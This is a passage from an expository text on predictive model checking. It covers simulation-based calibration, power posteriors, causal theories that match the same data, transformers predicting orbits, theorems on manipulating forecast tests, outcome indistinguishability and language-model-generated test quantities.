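Averaging new observations reduces their noise but not the error in the estimate of μ. Even with unlimited new observations, the rejection rate stays below 54%, because one analysis makes only one error in μ, and that error may be small. A reviewer who can check ten separate analyses by the same method, each against the average of 1,000 new observations, will detect the fault about 97% of the time. With forecasts of single observations, the reviewer would need about 150,000 analyses to reach 80% power.

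Checking the average of the original 100 observations would not help, because both posteriors centre on it.

### Finding the part at fault

Suppose the average of 1,000 new observations is 0.15 above the forecast, whose reported standard deviation is 0.045. The check fails, but the reviewer doesn't know why. The computation may have made the posterior too narrow, the likelihood may be wrong because the mean has risen since the analyst collected the data, or the prior may be too confident. A normal prior with variance 1/900, centred on the sample average, would give the same posterior as the faulty method even if the computation were exact.

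Simulation-based calibration checking tests the computation. The analyst draws a parameter value from the prior, simulates a dataset from it, runs the fitting program on that dataset, and counts how many posterior draws fall below the value that generated the data. Over many repetitions, these counts are uniformly distributed if the computation is correct. If the posterior is too narrow, the true value too often lies below or above nearly all the draws. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) recommends also comparing quantities that depend on the data, such as the likelihood, because a program that ignored the data and returned the prior would pass a check on the parameters alone. A failure does not show whether the simulator, the coded model or the algorithm is wrong. The method never uses real data, so the paper advises combining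 it with posterior predictive checks. An outside reviewer can run it without reading the code, but needs a prior to simulate from and a fitting program that accepts new datasets.

### Published cases of good forecasts from bad posteriors

The worked example is an instance of a general result. In *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) studied posteriors in which the analyst raises the likelihood to a power τ before multiplying it by the prior. With a flat prior and normal data, this divides the posterior variance by τ, so τ = 10 gives the faulty posterior above. They simulated 1,000 datasets from a standard normal distribution and varied τ from 0.01 to 100. Changing τ made almost no difference to how close the forecasts were to the truth once τ was above a threshold, which fell as the sample grew.

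They also proved that the effect of τ on the forecasts vanishes in large samples, even if the model is wrong, provided that the posterior concentrates around a single value as the data accumulate. In small samples, τ can matter. A coin that sometimes lands tails can still give ten heads in a row, and an analyst who then used only the best estimate of θ would conclude that tails are impossible. Any posterior with some width would give a better forecast.

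A posterior that is far too wide can also give good forecasts. Frazier, Maneesoonthorn and colleagues (2017), in *Approximate Bayesian Forecasting*, tested approximate Bayesian computation, which draws parameter values from the prior, simulates data from each and keeps the values whose simulated data resemble the real data. They applied it to a series of 100 counts, each made up of survivors from the previous count and new arrivals. The approximate posterior for the arrival rate was much wider than the exact one, but the forecasts were almost identical. Over 100 forecasts of the next count, both methods had an average log score of −1.89 and an average quadratic score of 0.17. The approximate method was also about 18 times faster.

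A wrong posterior can even predict better than the exact one. In *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) simulated 100 observations of an outcome that rose with an input at a true slope of 1. The noise also grew with the input, but the model assumed it was constant and smaller than it really was. They scored the exact posterior and a series of increasingly wide approximations by the average log probability each gave to 10,000 new observations.

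The widest approximation had the best score, although it was the furthest from the exact posterior. The model underestimated the noise, and the excess uncertainty about the slope made up for this by widening the forecasts. The exact posterior gave a 95% interval for the slope of 0.63 to 1.07, which shows that the outcome rises with the input. But the widest approximation gave −0.29 to 1.99, so an analyst who chose it could not rule out a slope of zero.

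Deshpande and colleagues also fitted a correct model to ten observations, and some approximations still scored better than the exact posterior, so misspecification is not the only cause. The score measures how close the forecasts are to the process that generates the data, and with so few observations the exact posterior can be some way from the truth. Deshpande and colleagues expect this discrepancy to disappear in large samples if the model is correct, though real models rarely are.

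Faulty inference or a wrong theory behind good predictions doesn't matter to someone who only wants more forecasts of the same kind, and Deshpande and colleagues accept predictive scores for that purpose. It matters when someone relies on the parameters, as a regulator does when judging a drug's effect, or uses the model to answer a different kind of question.

### Asking for predictions that depend on the parameters

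A reviewer who wants to test the posterior should ask for predictions in which uncertainty about the parameters outweighs the noise. Examples are predictions of the average of many observations and joint predictions of several outcomes that share the same parameters.

*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters and a coin. One believes that the coin lands heads two thirds of the time. The other believes there is a 2/3 chance that it always lands heads and a 1/3 chance that it always lands tails. Both give the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads, so forecasts of a single toss cannot distinguish them. But the first gives ten tails in a row a probability of 1 in 59,049, while the second gives it 1 in 3.

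They prove that, under some technical conditions, the error in joint predictions approaches the error in the posterior as the number of outcomes grows. They measure both errors by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. So a reviewer with enough joint predictions could in principle assess the posterior without seeing it. *The Neural Testbed* (2021), a benchmark for deep-learning methods, found clear differences between methods when it scored their joint predictions of ten outcomes.

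Joint predictions also matter for decisions. Wen and colleagues describe a service that recommends two films to a user who belongs to one of two equally likely types. Film 1 is almost certain to please one type and displease the other, and film 2 does the reverse. Films 3 and 4 each have a 62% chance of pleasing a random user. A service that ranks films individually recommends films 3 and 4, which leaves more than a 10% chance that the user likes neither. Films 1 and 2 are almost certain to include one that the user likes.

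Predictions far outside the range of the data also depend heavily on the parameters. Suppose an analyst fits a straight line to 100 observations with noise variance 1, where the inputs have mean 0 and variance 1. The posterior variance of the slope is about 0.01, so at an input of 20, uncertainty about the slope adds 400 × 0.01 = 4 to the forecast variance. If the posterior variance is ten times too small, it adds only 0.4. The forecast variance, including noise, is then 1.4 instead of 5, and a check on a single outcome at the 0.05 level rejects the forecast about 30% of the time. However, a failure so far from the data could equally mean that the true relationship is curved.

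### Two theories with the same predictions

Even a perfect posterior within one theory does not show that the theory is right. Suppose X and Y are standard normal variables with a correlation of 0.6. Under one theory, X causes Y, and Y equals 0.6X plus independent noise with variance 0.64. Under the other, Y causes X in the same way. Both theories imply the same joint distribution of X and Y, so they give every possible dataset the same probability.

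No check on observed data can distinguish the two theories, whether it reuses the data, recalibrates the p-value or holds data back. An analyst who starts with even odds on them will still have even odds no matter how many observations they collect.

An experiment can distinguish the two theories. When someone sets X to 2 and leaves everything else alone, the expected value of Y is 1.2 if X causes Y, and 0 if Y causes X, because changing an effect does not change its cause. When someone only observes that X is 2, both theories predict an average Y of 1.2. A third theory, in which an unseen factor causes both X and Y, also fits the observed data perfectly. An experimenter would have to set Y, not X, to distinguish it from the theory that Y causes X.

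| Theory | Expected Y on observing X = 2 | Expected Y on setting X to 2 | Expected X on setting Y to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Y causes X | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| An unseen factor causes both | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |

A reviewer can usually tell the first two theories apart by setting X to 2 in ten separate trials and checking whether the average Y is closer to 1.2 (X causes Y) or to 0 (Y causes X). This test picks the wrong theory about 0.9% of the time if X causes Y and 2.9% of the time if Y causes X.

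Data from changed conditions can sometimes replace the experiment. Suppose that outside influences on X are stronger in another population, so the variance of X is 4 there instead of 1. If X causes Y, the line that best predicts Y from X still has a slope of 0.6. If Y causes X, the slope falls to 0.6/4, or 0.15. This comparison requires knowing that the change acted on X and not on Y.

The exact tie depends on linear relationships and normal noise. With other kinds of noise, the observed data can contain evidence of the direction of causation, which a reviewer could look for with a suitable test quantity.

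### A transformer that predicts orbits

Johannes Kepler's and Isaac Newton's theories of planetary motion make the same predictions over a wide range of data. Kepler described each planet's orbit as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. Newton's law also gives quantities that Kepler's ellipses do not, such as the strength of the sun's pull on a planet.

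Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a neural network that predicts orbits learns anything like Newton's law. They simulated solar systems with one to ten planets and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They then trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the next position. The training data contained 10 million sequences and 20 billion tokens, the units of input a transformer processes.

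The network predicted orbits very accurately. On solar systems it had not seen, its R², the share of variation that the predictions account for, was above 0.9999. One step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last known position, and a hundred steps ahead it was about 1,000 times smaller. A holdout check on orbits would have revealed few problems.

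Vafa and colleagues then applied what they call an inductive bias probe. Inductive bias is a learning system's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when the data allow several. The probe adapts the network to many small new tasks and examines how it generalises:

1. Build 100 small datasets of 100 examples. Each example pairs a stretch of orbit with a number computed from the planet's state, which consists of its position and velocity relative to the sun and the masses. Each dataset uses a different, randomly chosen formula.
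2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset, which means continuing its training on the new task.
3. Collect every copy's predictions for the same set of new inputs.
4. Repeat the exercise with an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state instead of the orbit.
5. Compare pairs of inputs. If the network generalises from the state, it should make similar predictions for a pair whenever the oracle does.

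The probe tests whether the network's guesses depend on the quantities that matter in Newton's theory. It doesn't score accuracy, because 100 examples are compatible with many formulas. The guesses mostly did not depend on those quantities. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

In a more direct test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network to predict the size of the force on a planet, using thousands of simulated systems. They then ran a symbolic regression, a computer search for the formula that best describes a set of numbers, on five samples of the network's predictions. It gave five different laws, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses, so distance had no effect. When the predictions came from an oracle with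 access to the true state, the search found the correct law in all five samples.

The formulas are weak evidence, since any search for a formula will return something odd when it is fitted to poor predictions. The disagreement between samples is better evidence, because a network that applied one law of gravity should have led to roughly the same formula each time.

Vafa and colleagues also tried an easier version. They trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses and gave it two correct outputs from each orbit before it predicted the others. The probe's results were still poor, and the search found a force proportional to m₁/exp(r), where r is the distance. In a test of three language models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro), each model received an orbit of 450 positions with the force at ten of them, but was not told that the numbers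 were forces. Most of their predictions for the other positions were also poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models might do better.

### Enough of the board to predict the next move

Experiments with the board game Othello suggest that accurate prediction may not require the right theory. Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network on transcripts of games, and the transformer's preferred next move was legal 99.9% of the time. They ran the probe using the board position as the state. Scores run from 0 for an uninformative network to 1 for a perfect one. The transformer scored 0.70 for treating move sequences that lead to the same board alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer not trained on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84 on the same two measures, so learning to predict moves had not given the network a useful representation of the board.

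Different boards can allow the same legal moves, so a network that only has to predict the next move can do so equally well without distinguishing them. Consistent with this, the transformer scored 0.46 at telling different boards apart when they had the same legal moves and 0.63 when they did not. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board with exactly the right legal moves.

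The probe's designers acknowledge that it can only test for a theory the reviewer names. A poor score shows that the network does not generalise according to that theory, but not what it uses instead.

### Newton or Kepler, depending on the context length

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied that the network failed because of how Vafa and colleagues had set it up. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started training with an unrelated set of numbers for each bin, so it had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that the best linear readout of a planet's position from the trained network had an R² of only about 0.86. A network that represents positions this poorly cannot reliably compute the distances that Newton's law requires.

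They therefore gave their own transformers the coordinates as continuous numbers. At first, small errors accumulated until the predicted planet crashed into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the past positions during training fixed this, and the networks then predicted better than versions that used binned coordinates.

The networks still did not represent Newton's force accurately until Liu and colleagues changed the context length, the number of past positions that the network can see. To find out what each network represented, they used linear probes, which search its internal activations for a weighted sum that tracks a chosen quantity:

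| Context length | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network represented the force almost perfectly when it was given two past positions, as Newton's theory would require, and the ellipse almost perfectly when it was given a hundred, as in Kepler's theory. Liu and colleagues explain that under Newton's law, the next position depends only on the last two if the time steps are short, while a long record lets the network fit an ellipse and continue along it.

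The Keplerian network predicted better because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force computed from two points. Someone who chose between the networks by their forecasts would have picked the one that represented the force less accurately. Liu and colleagues conclude that accurate prediction is necessary but not sufficient for understanding the mechanism.

Their result covers only simulations in which every planet orbits a sun of the same mass, so the force depends only on the planet's current position. In the earlier study, the sun's mass varied from 0.5 to 5 times that of the real sun. Two positions determine a planet's velocity but not its acceleration, so a network given only two could not have inferred the pull of a sun of unknown mass.

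The two studies also rely on different evidence. Liu and colleagues looked inside the network, but Vafa and colleagues point out that a probe can find a quantity the network does not use. To be fully Newtonian, a network would also have to apply the force correctly in a new task.

### Predictions that tell theories apart

In both sets of simulations, the planets do not attract one another and each sun's mass stays constant, so every orbit is a perfect ellipse. Kepler's geometry therefore predicts positions as well as Newton's law does, and more orbits of this kind would not distinguish the two. Under Newton's law, a planet on a circular orbit would escape if the sun suddenly lost half its mass, because the planet's speed would then equal the escape speed. A network that continued the ellipse through past positions would instead predict another lap.

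A reviewer who wants to know which theory lies behind good forecasts should therefore look for questions on which the rival theories disagree. Three kinds of prediction are especially useful:

- the result of an intervention, such as setting X to 2
- the answer to a new task, such as finding the force from an orbit
- the outcome under changed conditions, such as a lighter sun or a population in which X varies more

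Somebody has to be able to carry out the intervention, which is possible in a drug trial but not with the sun. A new task requires a system that can answer the question directly, or permission to fine-tune one that can't. The changed conditions need to have occurred somewhere, and the reviewer needs to know what changed. In all three cases, it is safest to obtain the prediction before the result exists, so that nobody can adjust the theory to fit it.

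The reviewer also needs at least one rival theory to know where to look. In the example with X and Y, a reviewer who had not thought of an unseen common cause could set X to 2, find that Y did not respond, and wrongly conclude that Y causes X.

When a network fails at a new task, such as predicting forces, the fault is again hard to locate. The network may lack the right theory, or fine-tuning on a few examples may have failed to draw on a theory that it does have. The oracle in the study by Vafa and colleagues shows that the examples were informative enough for a model that starts from the true state, but not that fine-tuning would have succeeded in a network that represented the state in some awkward form. Success is easier to interpret if the task was genuinely new, because a system with the wrong theory would probably have failed.

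## Whether a record of good forecasts proves knowledge

The network that predicted orbits had learned a great deal about how planets move, even though it did not have Newton's theory. But a long record of good forecasts often does not prove that the forecaster knows anything about the process. Several theorems show that a forecaster who knows nothing about a process can pass many of the tests people use to judge forecasts. Whether such a forecaster can pass depends on what the tester sees and assumes.

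### Judging only the record

The statistician Philip Dawid set out the prequential approach in *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984). A forecaster gives a probability for each event just before it happens, and a critic looks only at those probabilities and the outcomes. Dawid and Vovk (1999), in *Prequential probability*, call this restriction the weak prequential principle. The critic ignores how the forecaster arrived at the probabilities and what the forecaster would have said if earlier events had turned out differently.

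One reason for the principle is that the record may be all there is to judge. A weather forecaster can issue a chance of rain every morning without following an explicit rule. Where a rule exists, the record shows only part of it. Suppose two forecasters both give a 50% chance of rain on Monday, and both will give 70% for Tuesday if Monday is wet. If Monday is dry, one will give 10% and the other 60%. Monday turns out wet, so both give 70% for Tuesday and their records are identical. But before Monday, one forecaster's rule implied a 40% chance of rain on Tuesday and the other's implied 65%. A criterion based on those figures could pass one forecaster and fail the other even though they issued the same forecasts.

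The tutorial *Prequential Analysis* notes that the approach also avoids using the data twice, including the indirect double use that remains when an analyst leaves out one observation at a time.

An ordinary p-value breaks the principle because it depends on the probabilities a model gives to data that did not occur. Dawid and Vovk therefore look for criteria that behave roughly the same way whatever rule produced the forecasts. In one of them, the critic adds up p(1 − p) for each forecast probability p until the total passes a number fixed in advance, then checks whether the count of events is close to the sum of the forecasts. If a forecaster gives 30% to each of 100 events, about 30 should happen, with a standard deviation of 4.6. If 42 happen, the gap is 2.6 standard deviations, which the critic can compare with the normal distribution without knowing anything else about the forecaster.

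Another criterion is based on an imaginary gambler who starts with £1, bets at the forecaster's odds and never goes into debt. If the forecaster's probabilities are right, the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. Suppose the forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain every day, the gambler bets as if the chance were 70%, and it rains on 70 days out of 100. Each wet day multiplies the gambler's money by 1.4 and each dry day by 0.6. The gambler ends with about £3,700, which is strong evidence that the forecaster's probabilities are wrong.

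### Calibration without knowledge

The most familiar criterion of this kind asks whether forecasts are calibrated, so that events given 30% happen about 30% of the time. The calibration score measures the departure from this:

K = Σ (nₚ/t) × (fₚ − p)²

Here t is the number of days, nₚ is the number of days with forecast p, and fₚ is the share of those days on which it rained. A score of 0 is perfect.

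A forecaster can get a perfect calibration score without much skill. Foster and Hart (2023) consider weather that alternates between wet and dry days. One forecaster gives the chance of rain as 100%, 0%, 100%, 0% and is always right, while another says 50% every day. Both get a perfect calibration score of 0. But the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, is 0 for the first forecaster and 0.25 for the second.

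Forecasting a 50% chance of rain every day is calibrated only if half the days are wet. But *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proves that a forecaster can become calibrated on any sequence of weather. The forecaster has to choose some forecasts at random, because an adversary who could predict each forecast could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so the score would never fall below 0.25.

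A simple method shows why randomizing helps. Suppose the forecaster uses only multiples of 10% and tracks a surplus for each one, which is the number of wet days on which they gave that forecast minus the number expected. The surplus at 0% can't be negative and the surplus at 100% can't be positive, so there is always a neighbouring pair of forecasts where the lower one has a surplus of zero or more and the upper one has a surplus of zero or less. The forecaster picks between these two at random, giving each a probability proportional to the size of the other's surplus.

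Suppose the surplus is +4 at 40% and −2 at 50%. The forecaster says 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3. The sum of the squared surpluses then rises on average by 0.55 if it rains and by 0.49 if it stays dry. Because these increases are small and nearly equal, no sequence of weather can make the surpluses grow quickly. In the long run, the observed frequencies stay within about one step of the forecasts, and smaller steps bring them closer. The method uses no meteorology. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, report that the error of randomized methods shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T forecasts, and prove that this rate is the best possible in general.

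A critic could demand more by checking calibration on subsets of days, like the slices of patients considered earlier. *Calibration*, a 2011 survey by Foster and Vohra, gives the example of weather that repeats two dry days and two wet ones. A constant forecast of 50% is calibrated over all days, over even days and over odd days, but it fails on days that follow two dry ones, which are always wet. However, Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra showed in 2003 that an ignorant forecaster can eventually pass every such check that a computer program could apply, all at once. The forecasts will match the past frequencies, but they may never come close to the true probabilities of what happens next.

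### Sandroni's theorem

*The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) shows that a forecaster with no knowledge can pass many tests besides calibration. Suppose a test uses only the forecasts and outcomes over a fixed number of days, and a forecaster who gives the true probabilities has at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever those probabilities are. Then a forecaster who knows the test but nothing about the weather can also pass with a probability of 95% on every possible sequence of outcomes.

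Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain for a single day. If that chance is correct, a test that fails the forecast on a wet day will fail an honest forecaster at least half the time, and so will a test that fails it on a dry day. A test that rarely fails honest forecasters must therefore pass a 50% forecast whether or not it rains.

Over a hundred days, a test can fail a constant forecast of 50%, for example if it rains every day. The ignorant forecaster then needs a lottery over forecasting rules, and Sandroni's proof shows that a suitable one exists. It treats testing as a game between the forecaster and an imaginary opponent, called Nature, who chooses the probabilities that govern the weather:

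1. Nature chooses a probability distribution P over all sequences of weather. The forecaster chooses a lottery over forecasting rules. The forecaster's payoff is the probability of passing, and Nature wants it to be low.
2. Suppose Nature has to move first and announce P. Each day the forecaster gives the probability that P implies, given the weather so far. These are the true probabilities, so the forecaster passes at least 95% of the time.
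3. Nature gains nothing by choosing P at random. A lottery over distributions is itself a distribution, and the forecaster can copy that one instead.
4. By Ky Fan's minimax theorem of 1953, the order of moves makes no difference to the payoff in a game like this. So there is a single lottery, chosen without knowing P, that passes 95% of the time (or as near to that as the forecaster likes) against every P.
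5. One of Nature's options is to put all the probability on a single sequence. The lottery therefore passes with the same probability on each individual sequence, including whichever one the tester eventually observes.

The proof shows that the lottery exists but gives no way to compute it. It also assumes that the forecaster knows the test and can do unlimited computation, that the truth could be any distribution, and that the test ends on a fixed date, which keeps the payoff continuous enough for Fan's theorem. Shmaya (2008) showed that the fixed end date is unnecessary if the test uses only the forecasts actually issued. Every such test can be manipulated, except those too irregular for probability theory to handle.

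Keeping the test secret helps less than one might expect. Foster and Vohra argue in their survey that a forecaster can treat a secret test as a random draw from known tests, and that if each of those tests rarely rejects the truth, their mixture also rarely rejects the truth. This assumes that the forecaster knows roughly how likely each test is. The theorem does not cover tests that the forecaster did not consider, and no single random method of choosing forecasts can pass every possible test.

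Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, describe how this affects a contract. Suppose a client pays an expert £1,000 for a theory and charges £10,000 if the theory fails a test that passes the truth 95% of the time. An expert who knows the truth expects to gain at least £500. An ignorant expert who chooses a theory with the right lottery can expect the same, however the data turn out. Both will sign the contract, so the penalty does not deter impostors as intended.

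Scoring rules such as the Brier score don't solve the problem either. They are good for comparing forecasters, but to certify one forecaster, the tester would have to know the best attainable score, which depends on the unknown process. A Brier score of 0.25 is the best anyone can expect on a fair coin, but very poor on weather that alternates. *Calibration and Expert Testing* (Olszewski, 2015) calls this field "strategic hypothesis testing" because the hypothesis comes from somebody who wants to pass the test.

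### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can fail

Each way around the theorem removes one of its assumptions. In 2006, Dekel and Feinberg proposed a test with no fixed end, in which the forecaster submits a complete theory in advance, including the forecasts it would make after histories that never happen. Both changes are necessary, because Shmaya's result covers endless tests that ignore the unrealized forecasts, and Olszewski and Sandroni show that the minimax argument still works for tests of complete theories that must accept a theory by some finite date.

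Dekel and Feinberg's test that resists manipulation relied on the continuum hypothesis, an assumption about infinite sets that the usual axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. Olszewski and Sandroni built one without it. In a simplified form, the tester lists infinitely many sequences of weather, the first of which might be rain every day. The test rejects a theory if the real weather matches the first sequence for so many days that the theory gave such a run a probability of at most 1/64. It also rejects the theory if the weather matches the second sequence for a run given a probability of at most 1/128, and so on, halving the limit each time. These limits add up to 1/32, so the test rejects a true theory with probability at most 1/32.

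A theory that gives each day a 50% chance of rain fails after six wet days from the start, and one that gives each day 90% fails after 40. A lottery between the two is certain to fail after 40 wet days. The list is the same for every theory, so for any lottery there are sequences that defeat nearly all the theories in it. (Theories that give a single infinite sequence a positive probability need a slightly different rule.)

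This is a weak safeguard in practice. The set of sequences that expose an ignorant forecaster is topologically large but may be very improbable. For any finite list of possible truths, the forecaster can find a lottery that will almost certainly pass the test if one of them is correct. Olszewski and Sandroni do not claim that an uninformed expert is likely to fail their test, and Foster and Vohra note that rejection could take an extremely long time.

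Restricting the theories is more practical. Suppose everyone agrees that the process is a coin with an unknown but constant share of heads, θ. The forecaster must name θ in advance, and passes if the share of heads in 1,000 tosses is within 3.1 percentage points of it. A forecaster who knows θ passes at least 95% of the time. An ignorant forecaster has to guess, and however it randomizes its guess, there is some θ for which it passes no more than one time in 16. The third step of Sandroni's proof fails here because a lottery over coins is not a coin with a constant θ, so a forecaster who must name a single θ cannot copy it.

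The drawback is that the test now rejects correct theories outside the agreed class, such as one in which θ drifts. Al-Najjar, Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Weinstein use a much wider class than coins. Foster and Vohra describe it as containing processes that a forecaster can learn from data, and for which new data eventually stop changing predictions of the distant future. The forecaster must also name a date by which they will have learned enough to predict long-run frequencies precisely.

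The tester can also compare rival experts. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) checks whether each expert is calibrated on the days that share the same combination of forecasts. If one expert says 40% and another says 30% on the same days, the event's frequency on those days can't match both. An expert who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass in the long run, whatever the others do. A false expert tested alongside a true one fails for all but a topologically small set of possible truths.

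Al-Najjar and Weinstein instead compare two experts by their likelihood ratio, which is the probability one expert's forecasts gave to the observed outcomes divided by the probability the other's gave. If one expert forecasts 70% every day, the other forecasts 50%, and the true probability is 70%, the ratio reaches 20 to 1 in favour of the first expert after about 36 days on average. Foster and Vohra report that the test reaches any desired precision in a fixed time and needs no forecasts for histories that did not occur.

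Comparing experts works only under certain conditions. If an expert knows both the rival's method and the rule for comparing them, the rival is just part of a known test, and Sandroni's theorem applies again. The guarantees above also require that one of the experts knows the truth. Olszewski and Sandroni showed elsewhere that if the tester must always select an expert who knows the truth, several ignorant experts can each produce forecasts that pass. Feinberg and Stewart have a stricter test that almost never passes two ignorant experts together, but it sometimes fails an expert who knows the truth.

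Fortnow and Vohra (2009) questioned the assumption that forecasters have unlimited computation. They designed a quick test in which the outcomes spell out a large number followed by its factors. If the factors are correct, the test fails any forecaster who gave them a low probability. Checking the factors takes only multiplication, but an ignorant forecaster would have to factor the number to be sure of passing, and no efficient method for that is known on ordinary computers. So manipulating some simple tests takes vastly more computation than running them. Calibration still doesn't prove knowledge, because the ignorant forecaster above achieved it with simple arithmetic.

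### Outcome indistinguishability

In these results, the tester sees a single sequence of events, which may never repeat any pattern. Medical and credit records are more favourable, since a tester can often treat them as many cases from one population. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, study this setting. A predictor assigns each person a probability, for example of surviving five years. The tester receives a person's record with either the real outcome or one simulated from the predicted probability, and the predictor passes if the tester can hardly tell which. Formally, for every test A in some agreed collection,

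|Pr(A = 1 on real outcomes) − Pr(A = 1 on simulated outcomes)| ≤ ε

This amounts to a holdout check with many test quantities. For example, the earlier model gave younger and older patients the same 10% risk of a complication. Suppose A equals 1 for an older patient with a complication. Half the patients are older and their true risk is 15%, so A equals 1 in 7.5% of real cases but 5% of simulated ones. The difference is 0.025, so the model fails if ε is smaller than that.

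Dwork and colleagues explain why Sandroni's theorem does not make such a check uninformative. The theorem covers tests that pass every truthful forecaster in every possible world, and such a test could never require older patients to have more complications. To pass the tests of Dwork and colleagues, a predictor only needs its simulated outcomes to give the same answer as the real ones, whatever that answer is, so it has to match this particular population.

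They define four levels of access. In the table, s is the circuit size of the tests, q is the number of queries each test makes, d is the length of a person's record in bits, and c is a constant that can differ between rows.

| Level | What the tester sees | Size of predictor that is always enough to pass |
|---|---|---|
| No access | Records and outcomes | c × s/ε² |
| Sample access | Also the prediction for each sampled person | c × s/ε² |
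| Oracle access | Also the predictor's answers about any other person, real or invented | s × q^(c/ε²) |
| Code access | Also the program itself | d^(2^(c/ε²)), for tests of polynomial size |

With no access to the model, passing is essentially equivalent to having the right average prediction in every subgroup that the tests can pick out. Seeing the predictions lets the tester also check calibration inside each subgroup. Suppose every patient's true risk is 10%, but a model gives 5% to half of them and 15% to the other half, chosen by a rule too complicated for the tests to reproduce. A tester who can't see the predictions finds the right number of complications in every subgroup, but one who can see them finds that patients given 15% have complications only 10% of the time. A predictor of about the same size can pass these stricter tests.

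A tester who can query the predictor can use its answers to check cases that would otherwise be too hard. Suppose a predictor must solve easy problems for one group of people to pass the tests on that group. The tester can then use those answers to check slightly harder problems in a second group, use the second group's answers to check a third, and so on. A quick test can therefore expose errors on problems that the tester could never solve alone.

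Predictors built to pass tests that query them are much larger. Dwork and colleagues build one by repeatedly finding a test that it fails and correcting it. Each correction includes a copy of the current predictor for every query the test makes, so with ten queries per test, five rounds of correction produce about 100,000 copies. They also show that some such growth is unavoidable if a standard conjecture about the difficulty of counting tightly linked groups in networks is true, because for some populations no predictor of modest size can then pass even quick tests that use queries.

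They conclude from this gap between the levels that auditors of risk scores used in courts should have at least query access. With the same computing power, auditors who can query the system can run much stronger tests than those who see only its past predictions. Auditors who can read the code can also use whatever they learn from it beyond the system's answers, and the known constructions for passing tests at that level are larger still.

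The table covers computation but not how many observations a learner needs. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) studies that question, starting from the no-access definition. Other later work treats calibration as a kind of indistinguishability and measures calibration error by how easily a given class of tests can distinguish the predicted world from the real one.

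Passing the tests at any level does not prove that a predictor has the true probabilities. Suppose half of a population is certain to have some outcome and the other half is certain not to, but no feasible computation on their records can separate the two halves. A predictor that gives everyone 50% then passes at every level, even when the tester can read its code. Dwork and colleagues describe this as learning an incorrect model that efficient inspection can't detect. The records can also lack the needed information. A genome identifies almost everyone uniquely but does not determine whether they will repay a loan, and no test restricted to genomes could show what a predictor is missing. One new measurement in each record might reveal it.

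## Automated predictive checks with language models

Statisticians are slow to devise test quantities for predictive audits, and an AI system could propose theories faster than people could write checks for them. Since 2024, researchers have used language models for parts of this work. Most of these systems use a language model to design the check, but one checks the language model itself.

### Test quantities written by a language model

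Li, Vajipey and colleagues (2024), in *CriticAL*, automated the choice of test quantities for Bayesian models. Their system needs a description of the dataset and its columns, the program that defines the model, and a set of replicated datasets. It works in four steps:

1. A language model, gpt-4-turbo, reads the description and the program and writes test quantities as short Python functions. It sees neither the data nor the replications.
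2. Ordinary code runs each function on the real data and on every replicated dataset, and computes the posterior predictive p-value.
3. The code applies the Bonferroni correction for the number of test quantities and keeps those that still fall below the threshold.
4. The language model describes each remaining discrepancy in words, for whoever will revise the model.

The language model can propose a pointless test quantity, but it cannot make the p-value small.

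Li and colleagues first tried the system on simulated measurements of radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. The radon level depended on the local uranium concentration and on whether the measurement came from the basement or the first floor. They added two irrelevant columns, county and soil type, and asked for critiques of a model that left out the floor. The system kept 5 of 20 critiques at a threshold of 0.01, and 4 of the 5 named the floor. The fifth was correct that the model did not reproduce the range of radon values, but it suggested no specific fix. A language model that was given the data and the radon model's predictions, but ran no tests, gave generic advice. Revisions based on that advice often added every available column.

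In a second experiment, Li and colleagues measured true and false positives on data generated from three kinds of model, including a heavy-tailed distribution and one for counts that vary more than a Poisson model allows. They fitted either the model that had generated the data, so that any detected fault was a false positive, or a model with a known fault, such as a normal distribution for heavy-tailed data. They used six pairs of model and dataset, with 20 random copies of each, and the language model proposed 24 test quantities per copy. At every false positive rate, its quantities detected more of the known faults than checks on the mean and variance did. Those checks are a weak baseline for the heavy-tailed data, because a fitted normal model reproduces both the mean and the variance.

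The final experiment used published models and real datasets. A language model revised each original model in response to the critiques, and Li and colleagues scored the results by leave-one-out prediction. The best revised model beat the original by more than two standard errors in 82% of cases, which would correspond to 14 out of 17.

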